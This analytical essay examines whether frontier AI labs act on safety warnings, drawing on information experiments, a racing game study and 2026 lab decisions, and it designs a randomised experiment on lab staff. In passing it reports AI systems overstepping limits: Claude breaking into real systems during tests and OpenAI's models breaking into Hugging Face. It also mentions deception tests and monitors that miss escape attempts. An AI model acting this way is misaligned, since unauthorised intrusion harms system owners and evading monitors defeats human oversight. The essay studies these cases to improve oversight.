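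Even allowing for the January incident, Anthropic may have failed to act on what it knew. By 30 July, it knew that Claude had broken into real systems during tests that accidentally had internet access. It saw accidental access as the danger, and designed the monitor it announced in August mainly to address that. It did not announce a suspension of deliberate internet access until October. The delay was reasonable if the July incidents seemed to result from configuration errors by one partner, which had built all the tests involved. But the incidents also showed that Claude could do harm on the live internet, and a more cautious lab might have suspended all internet access in August while it checked.

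An information experiment cannot detect this kind of delay, because the researchers give each participant the fact. A lab has to find it first, sometimes among hundreds of millions of records. The lab needs better monitoring and more outside checks if its staff act promptly once they know, but better monitoring won't help if they know and do nothing.

### Information as a cause

The GPT-4o episode is the best evidence that information changed a decision. OpenAI released the update and decided to roll it back within four days, and its managers, products and rules can hardly have changed much in that time. The evidence changed most, from a few testers' unease to the behaviour of a model in daily use. But users were also complaining by then, so embarrassment may have influenced the rollback. The release was also easy to reverse because the previous version was ready to use.

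The effect of information is harder to isolate in the two 2026 cases. OpenAI had the results of its deception tests before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it had also just been through the Hugging Face break-in and was rewriting its safety rules. Anthropic suspended internet access after finding Claude's unintended actions, but it also had to explain those actions to the White House and several government agencies. Without these other pressures, either lab might have responded more slowly to the same findings.

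We also can't tell from the three episodes how often labs go ahead despite a warning, because other cases may not have become public. The public learned about the GPT-4o testers only after the launch had failed, and about GPT-6.1 Astra through a newspaper. A lab could estimate its own rate by listing every concern testers raised before a launch, how strong it was, and whether the launch went ahead.

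## How lab incentives differ from those of the firms studied

The German tax advisors had good business reasons to keep hiring after they learned how much of their work computers could do, and their hiring put nobody outside their firms in danger. A frontier lab that keeps its launch date after a safety warning may put people outside the lab at risk, but it can lose a lead over its rivals by delaying. Labs also have full-time risk experts, written safety rules and outside evaluators, which a nine-person tax firm lacks.

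These differences should make a lab more likely than an ordinary firm to act on a warning when a safeguard would take little time or money, and less likely when the only good response is a long delay. This is a judgement based on incentives and a few cases, because nobody has run the same experiment on both kinds of company.

### A tax firm and a frontier lab compared

For both labs and the firms studied, the decision to act depends on how a measure's cost compares with the loss it can be expected to prevent. The table shows whether each difference in their incentives should widen or narrow the gap between what a lab believes and what it does.

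| | Tax firm deciding on hiring | Frontier lab deciding on safety | Effect on the gap at a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Mainly the firm and its staff | Mainly people outside the lab | Wider |
| Cost of delay | Small | Large, because a few weeks can use up much of a lead | Wider |
| Rivals | Short of staff too, with clients to spare | Close behind or just ahead | Wider if they rush, narrower if they hold back |
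| Authority of the informed person | Usually the owner | Often a researcher who can only advise | Wider |
| Prior knowledge of the risk | Most advisors' estimates were too low | Staff study the risk for a living | Unclear |
| Written rules | None on automation | Safety frameworks | Narrower |
| Outside scrutiny | Little | Evaluators, press, governments and courts | Narrower |

The last column is based on the aims that labs state. A lab that cared only about profit would have no belief–action gap when it ignored a danger to outsiders, but labs say they care about more than that. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company was founded partly to reduce the risk from everyone's AI. Judged by that aim, a lab should give full weight to harm to outsiders.

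Prior knowledge is hard to classify because its effect depends on what lab employees are told. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon develop faster than people can understand or control it. Telling these employees that AI is dangerous would hardly change their beliefs. They have already decided to work at a lab despite the danger, and some people who could not accept it have left. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one former Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned over safety concerns. A test result on a new model could change employees' beliefs more, because even an expert cannot know it in advance.

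### Who pays for harm and for delay

Suppose again that an accident would cost a lab $2 billion and other people $20 billion, and that some measure would halve the chance of it. The table gives the lowest chance of an accident at which the measure is worth its cost.

| Cost of the measure | Lab counts only its own $2 billion | Lab must also pay victims $5 billion | Lab counts everyone's $22 billion |
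|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million (a safeguard) | 5% | 1.4% | 0.45% |
| $500 million (a long delay) | 50% | 14% | 4.5% |

A lab that counts only its own losses would accept the long delay only if it thought the chance of an accident was at least 50%. Even a lab that counts everyone's losses would accept it only if it thought the chance was at least 4.5%, which is high for a disaster. A warning that justifies a new filter may therefore fall far short of justifying a delay, whichever losses the lab counts.

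Large companies can pay for more of the harm they cause than small ones can. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It could compensate the victims of many accidents, but not of the very largest.

Competition makes a delay more damaging to a lab and can also make it less beneficial. If a rival would release an equally dangerous model two months later, a lab that withholds its own model prevents only two months of danger. Even making its own model perfectly safe would then remove only a small share of the harm. Amodei writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The employees who signed the July statement described each company as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research.

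### An experiment on racing with a rival

Firms in the euro area planned to spend more on AI after learning that domestic competitors were investing in it, but they were not choosing between speed and safety. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) designed a game about that choice for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, and 340 finished. The players were ordinary Prolific users with an average age of 28, not AI developers.

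Each player ran an imaginary company and raced against one other player. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races should last nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

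Unsafe moves put only the player who made them at risk, and only if that player won or tied. A winner who had always played Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything earned in the race, depending on the version of the game, and a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had half that chance. Players knew the maximum chance from the start.

Raising the maximum chance of losing everything from 60% to 90% had no detectable effect on players' choices. They chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both versions, which gave an average winner roughly a one-in-three chance of losing everything under the lower maximum and a one-in-two chance under the higher one. Fernández Domingos and Han had pre-registered this as their main comparison. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about 6 percentage points either side of zero, but the true range is probably wider because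 the two players in a pair influenced each other. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is possible. Players' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

The researchers later added the 10% version, in which players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That is significantly more in a simple comparison, but not after adjusting for players' characteristics and partners' influence on each other. The three versions also ran on different dates and attracted different people. South Africans made up 23% of players in the 60% version, 43% in the 90% version and 69% in the 10% version. The comparisons between risk levels are therefore weaker than if the researchers had randomly assigned players to all three versions on the same days.

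Players may also have had good reason to take some risk in every version. The next table shows a player's average earnings, calculated from the rules, over nine rounds against a rival who always chooses Safe.

| Unsafe moves out of nine | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| All nine | 109 | 49 | 12 |

One Unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize, and even in the riskiest version of the game, that move has only a 10% chance of losing everything. But a rival who realizes this will make an Unsafe move too, and the first player then needs a second one to get ahead. Because the prize goes to whoever is slightly less safe, two cautious players can push each other into taking large risks.

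After finding no effect of the risk level, Fernández Domingos and Han ran exploratory analyses of what happened during the races. Such analyses are more likely to turn up chance patterns. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). At those odds, a player who chose Unsafe half the time after a rival's Safe move would choose it about 65% of the time after an Unsafe one. The figure applies to players who had just played Safe and had an average position in the race. The coefficient was only 0.282 (p = 0.057) in the type of statistical model that the researchers had pre-registered, which allows for some pairs playing Unsafe more than others throughout.

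Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was significant (p = 0.048) only in the analysis that also controlled for each player's first move. Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was slight and in the opposite direction. The paper's title says that falling behind "drives" unsafe development, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

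The analysis also cannot show that one player's move caused the other's, as the researchers acknowledge. A rival might play Unsafe because of something the player did two rounds earlier. Fernández Domingos and Han built a mathematical model in which strategies that copy the rival's last move do well at the higher risk levels. They chose the model's strategies after seeing how people had played, so its fit to the results is not independent evidence.

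The game leaves out harm to outsiders, which is the main reason to worry about AI labs. Players risked only their own winnings, and an accident could not hurt those who lost the race. People might take fewer risks if an accident hurt others, or more if they did not bear the loss themselves. The finding about rivals is still useful because it agrees with the firm experiments on competitors. News that a rival has added safeguards might change a lab's decision more than another estimate of the danger would.

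### Anthropic's decision to slow down

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had pushed back pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said this would give Anthropic time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve alignment. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents".

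Anthropic had also taken several other steps, as Nolan and CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) report:

- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved the classifiers that block misuse.
- It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.
- It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others.
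- It gave outside evaluators, including METR, access to its models similar to an employee's.
- It promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable.

Some of these measures slow a lab down. A lab with a three-month lead loses about half of it by waiting six weeks, and assigning researchers to security leaves fewer to build the next product.

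The training delay is unusual because it did not follow an incident. Earlier in the year, Axios had reported that Anthropic paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions. The November decision seems to have followed a more gradual change of mind. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the past few months had convinced him that AI companies must slow down, partly because progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

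One would expect this sequence if evidence changed a belief and the belief then changed a decision. Because Amodei runs the company, it also fits Menkhoff's finding that information led to AI adoption when the person who received it had high authority. A junior researcher who reached the same conclusion could only have recommended a delay.

But Anthropic was also under outside pressure. On 19 November, the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered at its headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that build their own successors. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety had said that Anthropic was not a safe lab. AI had also been an important issue in that month's US elections, and Amodei used the essay announcing the delay to propose new laws. Any of these could have influenced the decision or its timing.

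The delay may do little to postpone dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a model estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. A three-day postponement would be only about 7% of the length of Anthropic's delay.

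By the same model, the 14-day wait would cause a longer delay if Anthropic kept to it while AI was speeding up its own development. It would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. These estimates are very uncertain and assume that Anthropic continues the wait, which it has called an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days far too short. If six more generations of Claude separated today's models from extremely powerful ones, as he supposes, the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

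Amodei said the six-week delay was mainly for improving security and alignment. If Anthropic uses it to prevent the theft of its most powerful model, the delay could be worthwhile even without postponing dangerous capabilities. To judge whether it was worthwhile, an outsider would need to know what the company improved.

People outside Anthropic can't easily check how much it gave up by pausing. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter thought an employee would expose a fake pause. The transfer of more than 100 people is stronger evidence that Anthropic gave something up, because it takes them off the work that makes models more capable.

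Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. Investors may have valued the company more for being careful, which would mean that a delay costs a lab less than its leaders might fear. They may also have been responding to rumours, which had spread over the preceding weekend, that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. One day's share price is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

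### Why labs might respond more than ordinary firms

Labs have some advantages over the firms in the experiments. Their experts can judge whether a warning is credible and often know which safeguard would help, unlike many of the engineers warned about biased data. Labs also have safety frameworks, with written rules for how to respond when a model gains certain capabilities. A tax firm has no such rule for when a computer can perform 80% of an assistant's tasks.

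Reputation among recruits gives labs another reason to act. Amodei says many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited chose it for some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in it after hearing this from a few people. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a lab that loses them by neglecting safety bears some of the harm that would otherwise fall only on outsiders, which increases the lab's own loss in the threshold rule.

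The evidence for this is Amodei's own experience, which he has an obvious interest in presenting favorably. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the effect exists but worries that job candidates may praise a practice because they think it will help them fit in at Anthropic. Other companies would then overestimate how much researchers care about the practice, and might adopt it, at least until they noticed that it did not help them hire. Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the frontier for its example to influence rivals, and this also encourages them to build powerful AI faster.

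A lab's reputation also depends on the safety measures outsiders can see, which may not be the ones that help most. Anthropic's six-week delay made headlines, but by Lifland's estimates the 14-day wait could postpone dangerous capabilities for longer. A lab that wants to look responsible has more reason to announce a pause than to spend the same money on an internal monitor that the public won't hear about.

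A stated mission can also influence decisions if leaders and staff believe in it. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts its interests, and sometimes does not. Both could be true of a lab that cares about outsiders but weighs their losses less than its own. Its threshold would fall between those in the first and last columns of the table of costs, and it would look principled about cheap safeguards but much less so about long delays.

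### Staff who share what they know

A lab's leaders can act on a warning only if somebody passes it on. An employee who reports a problem may suffer for it and get little reward, much as the cutters in Pakistan's football factories would have if they had praised the new die.

In October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company was no more specific in public (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also sent staff an internal memo (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

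The researchers gave a different account. Korbak was METR's technical contact when it investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time. They also denied being the source of a leak to the press.

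A lab has good reason to protect some information, since details of a model's hacking ability or its security could help an attacker. Without seeing the policies and the messages, outsiders cannot tell whether the three employees broke clear rules or OpenAI punished them for conduct it had previously accepted. If they broke clear rules, other employees can still raise concerns safely by following those rules. If OpenAI punished conduct it had accepted, employees cannot tell what is safe to share, and the cautious ones will share less.

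The letter says the dismissals and the way OpenAI communicated them had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is the impression of three people with a strong interest in the dispute, and nobody has published a measurement. OpenAI could check by comparing how often staff raised concerns or contacted outside evaluators before and after October. A fall in reports might only mean there were fewer problems to report, but a fall during a period of frequent incidents would suggest that people were afraid.

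OpenAI's own safety tests had led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra within about two weeks of the dismissals. A lab can therefore take its staff's evidence seriously while restricting what they tell outsiders. But if staff also become less willing to speak up inside the company, its leaders may go ahead with a launch because they never heard about a problem, which would look the same to outsiders as ignoring a warning.

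### Auditors and lawsuits

The US government has begun to add outside checks. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

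The AI companies will hire the auditors themselves, and in Gujarat that arrangement led to widespread false reports. An AI auditor who wants to be hired again may likewise hesitate to call a model dangerous. Even honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat mainly where the regulator was likely to punish the polluter. Under a voluntary agreement, an AI company has less to fear from a bad report, unless the report becomes public or the government threatens stronger measures. Amodei has proposed one such measure, a law that would let the government block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public.

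Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm it has done to others. On 14 October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases assisted suicide or violence or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

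In the invented example, having to pay victims $5 billion lowered the lab's threshold for adding a safeguard from 5% to 1.4%. The real effect depends on how likely the company thinks it is to lose, how much it would pay and how soon. Lawsuits should work best for harms like those in the complaints, where a court can identify the victim and examine the conversation. They work less well for a theft of model weights that leads to an attack two years later, because the victims may never be able to show where the attacker got the model.

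Amodei argues that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with safety laws. He also thinks liability alone is not enough, and Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

Lawsuits could discourage a company from looking for problems, because a written warning that nobody acted on can become evidence against the company in court. The company can reduce that risk by acting on warnings, but also by running fewer tests or telling staff not to write their worries down. Evaluators with an employee's access make it harder to avoid finding problems this way, because they can run tests the company would rather skip.

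## How an experiment on lab staff could be run

Researchers could run a useful experiment inside a single lab by randomising when staff hear a piece of safety evidence, then counting the actions they take in response. With 100 people in each group, the study would reliably detect only a large change in behaviour. Detecting a moderate change would take several hundred people, and probably more than one lab.

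Nobody appears to have registered or proposed a randomised study like this. The closest study is an anonymous survey by AIWI, a non-profit that works on protections for AI employees. Staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. The survey asks what concerns they could raise, what stops them from doing so and how their companies evaluate concerns. It doesn't give staff any new information, so their answers can't show how evidence changes decisions.

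### Lessons from labs' own surveys

Labs already survey their staff. Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers about how they use Claude. xAI's safety framework includes a plan to ask employees for their projections of AI progress, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls unique.

Anthropic also surveyed staff for a risk report in February 2026. It asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and relied mainly on their answers when it concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence.

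METR found several faults in the survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which covered any chance below 50%. Anthropic told staff in the title and introduction that it would use the survey to rule a higher danger level in or out. Five people initially gave answers that implied more risk, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey.

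An experiment could avoid these problems fairly easily by letting participants enter any percentage, using a neutral title, and asking everyone the same follow-up questions.

### Two surveys and two briefings

A German trial, registered as *Firms’ Reactions to Information about Workers’ AI Acceptance* (Ehrgott, Hottenrott and Lergetporer, 2025), is a good model for the timing. The plan is to survey the same managers twice. In the first survey, managers estimate how many workers in their sector view AI favourably. About three to four weeks later, a random half see the true figure beside their own estimate. The researchers planned for up to 2,000 firms in each group and intend to compare the answers with firms' actual use of AI later.

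Researchers can use the first survey to find out what people misjudge most before choosing which fact to present. The survey also records each person's prior, so that nobody can change their estimate after seeing the right answer, as some Italian firms apparently did.

At a lab, the study could take about eight weeks:

1. In week 1, participants guess the results of several recent safety tests and estimate the chance of a particular failure in the lab's next model. They also say how high that chance would have to be for them to want a launch delayed.
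2. In week 4, researchers choose the test result that staff misjudged most. Half the teams, chosen at random, attend a short briefing on it. The others attend an equally long briefing on an unrelated subject. Everyone then estimates the chance of failure again.
3. From week 4 to week 8, researchers record what people in both groups do.
4. In week 8, participants give their estimates once more, and then the groups swap briefings.

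Participants should include safety researchers, other researchers, product staff and the people who approve releases. The experimenters should randomly assign teams within each type of work and balance the groups by seniority. Dominski (2025) registered a similar precaution, using country, gender and age, for the trial on US and UK managers in *AI Adoption, Manager Beliefs, and Hiring Intentions*. Seniority could matter more at a lab. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, says that more senior employees are more worried about AI.

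Because many of these people already worry about AI in general, the briefing should cover a specific risk, such as how often a particular monitor misses a model's attempt to reach the internet. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, but even he might misjudge how often that monitor fails.

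### Varying the source, the fix and the rivals

Researchers would also want to know whether staff respond more when a briefing presents strong evidence, comes from an outside source, includes a workable fix, or reports that rivals are acting too. Testing every combination of these four features would require 16 versions of the briefing, each with its own group of staff, and no lab has enough people to do this.

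An experiment using realistic scenarios would need far fewer participants, because each could judge eight fictional releases. Each feature would appear in four of the eight, chosen at random. For example, one release might combine a worrying result from an outside evaluator, no known fix and a rival that has just delayed its own model. Participants would choose between approving the release, asking for more tests, requiring a safeguard and delaying. AI researchers are willing to answer hypothetical questions, since 582 of them completed the survey for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*.

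Requesting extra tests should have a real downside for participants, so that they have less reason to request every test on the list. The lab could promise to pick one of the requested tests by lottery and run it using staff time from the team of whoever requested it.

The feature about rivals needs care when the briefing is real rather than fictional. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* presents a mathematical model in which companies learn how capable their competitors are. If they learn they are far apart, they compete less and a disaster becomes less likely, but if they learn they are close, they may take more risks. A real briefing should therefore describe rivals' published safeguards but not how capable their models are.

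### What to measure

| Step | What researchers would record |
|---|---|
| Attention | Answers to two factual questions about the briefing |
| Belief | Estimated chance of the failure, from 0% to 100% |
| Intention | What the person plans to do in the next month |
| Action | Requests for tests, staff hours moved to safety work, launch conditions proposed |
| Decision | Votes on a release, safeguards required, launch dates changed |

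The last two rows matter most, and labs already keep many of the necessary records. At OpenAI, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group can recommend approving a release, testing further or adding protections, according to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Researchers could count how often each group of staff sends a concern to the Safety Advisory Group and record what it then recommends. *An Experiment on AI Adoption* includes a similar plan to check Italian firms' answers against employment records.

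Researchers can use the question about when to delay a launch to find each participant's threshold for acting. If a participant's risk estimate rises above that threshold and they do nothing, they may have a belief–action gap.

### Withholding evidence

It would be wrong to withhold real safety evidence from a control group that might need it. The swap in week 8 limits the delay to four weeks, but even that is too long for an urgent finding. So the briefing should use evidence that is already public, and any serious new evidence should go to everyone immediately, even if that ruins the experiment.

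Another option is to inform both groups from the start, as in the recession experiment. *Steering clear of experimental economics hazards* recommends this design if the true answer is uncertain. If two credible experts disagree about a risk, half the staff could read one expert's estimate first and the rest could read the other's first, with everyone seeing both by the end.

Researchers could also give all participants the same public evidence in different forms. If a lab and an outside evaluator have both written about an incident, half the participants, chosen at random, could read the lab's account and the rest could read the evaluator's. Presentation affects what AI researchers like. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* found that researchers tended to prefer an essay by Jacob Steinhardt on how AI changes as it grows to a report by Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking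 AI. But people can enjoy an essay without acting on it, so a new study should record their decisions as well as their ratings.

### Few labs, talkative colleagues and constant news

Randomising whole companies would not work. Six companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors, and there are only 20 ways to choose three of them to inform about the risks. Even if all three informed companies delayed a launch and none of the others did, a two-sided test would give a p-value of 0.10.

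Randomising individuals creates a different problem, because colleagues talk to each other. If 30% of the control group heard the evidence from colleagues and responded as if they had attended the briefing, a true effect of 16.5 points would be measured as 11.6. Assigning everyone on a team to the same group reduces this spillover, and asking participants at the end what they had heard from colleagues would show how much remained.

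News also reaches both groups. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists three major disclosures by AI labs from 7 April to 21 July 2026, the last of which was OpenAI's account of the break-in at Hugging Face. A disclosure like that could alarm both groups so much that a briefing made no further difference. Short measurement periods make this less likely, and repeating the study a few months later would show whether one week's news had distorted the results.

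### Getting labs and staff to agree

A lab might refuse to take part because the results could embarrass it or end up in a lawsuit. It might also agree and later block publication. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its risk report, though it did not ask for any redactions. Researchers should register the study publicly before it begins and agree with the lab that it may remove security details but not suppress the results.

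The new auditors could make a study easier to arrange. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies have also set January dates for board reviews. An auditor with findings for 20 teams probably can't brief them all on the same day, and could choose the order by lottery with little extra work. Teams briefed in the second month would serve as the control group for those briefed in the first.

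Staff also need to feel safe answering honestly. OpenAI (2026) has published a policy that protects employees who raise concerns, but Korbak and colleagues say their dismissals left former colleagues unsure what they may share with outsiders. Someone who believes a launch is dangerous may not want the company to have a record of both that belief and their failure to object.

Full anonymity would prevent researchers from linking people's beliefs to their later actions. A university could instead hold the list that matches names to code numbers, and give the lab only results for large groups. The people who approve releases would still be easy to identify, because there are few of them. Researchers might have to combine this group's answers across several labs before publishing anything.

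Participants may also try to please the researchers. The World Bank's advice on information experiments includes having a different organisation run the follow-up survey, ostensibly for another purpose. That would be a bad idea at a lab where staff already worry about hidden motives. Company records of what people did are a better solution and don't require misleading anyone.

### How many people the study needs

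For a study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the share who act in the control group and p₂ the share who act after the briefing. The table assumes that 15% of the control group act, the same as the share of Gates's interviewees who reported a new action at work.

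| Share acting after the briefing | Rise (points) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | about 900 |
| 24.4% | 9.4 | about 280 |
| 31.5% | 16.5 | about 100 |

With 100 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect an effect only if the briefing roughly doubled the number who act. Detecting a rise of 9.4 percentage points, the increase Brüll and colleagues reported in tax advisors' plans to adopt AI, would take nearly three times as many people. If a survey like Anthropic's again reached 132 staff, two groups of 66 could reliably detect only a rise of about 21 points or more.

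Assigning whole teams requires more people, because teammates tend to behave alike. The number needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the team size and ρ is the share of the variation in behaviour that comes from differences between teams. With teams of eight and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 1.7, so each group needs 476 people instead of 280. The total of about 950 is more than twice the number of OpenAI employees (394) who signed the July statement on slowing AI development.

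Some people will also skip the second survey. If 30% do, a study that needs 280 answers per group must start with 400 people in each group. Fewer people would be missing from company records, and counting what everyone did in the month before the briefing would make the comparison more precise.

The scenarios need a much smaller sample because each person gives eight answers, which can be compared with one another. With 132 people, researchers could detect an effect of about 7 points for each feature, assuming the feature affects most people similarly. A single lab could therefore find out what makes its staff more cautious in the scenarios, even if it had too few staff to detect a moderate change in their work.

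### How to interpret a null result

Suppose each group has 100 people and 15 of them act. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −10 to +10 points, so the experiment could not rule out a rise of 9.4 points. With 280 people per group and the same 15%, the interval would run from about −6 to +6 points, which would rule out a rise of that size. These figures assume that people are assigned individually, and assigning whole teams would widen both intervals.

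Even a precise null result would not show a belief–action gap if people did not believe the briefing, or if it raised few people's estimates of the risk above the level at which they would want a delay. If it did so for only 12 people in 100, the share who acted could rise by at most 12 percentage points. A study with 100 people per group would fail to detect a rise of that size over 40% of the time.

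The average could also hide opposite responses. As Haaland and colleagues point out, the same fact raises some people's estimates and lowers others'. An employee who expected a monitor to miss half of all escape attempts would be reassured to learn that it misses a fifth, and might cancel a planned test.

The best place to look for a belief–action gap is among people whose risk estimates in week 1 were just below the level at which they would want a delay. Researchers can identify them before the briefing, so random assignment still gives a fair comparison. If the briefing moves most of them past that level and they still do nothing, a gap is likely, and researchers should ask them what stopped them. If they request more tests or propose stricter launch conditions but the release goes ahead unchanged, researchers should instead ask the people who approved it.
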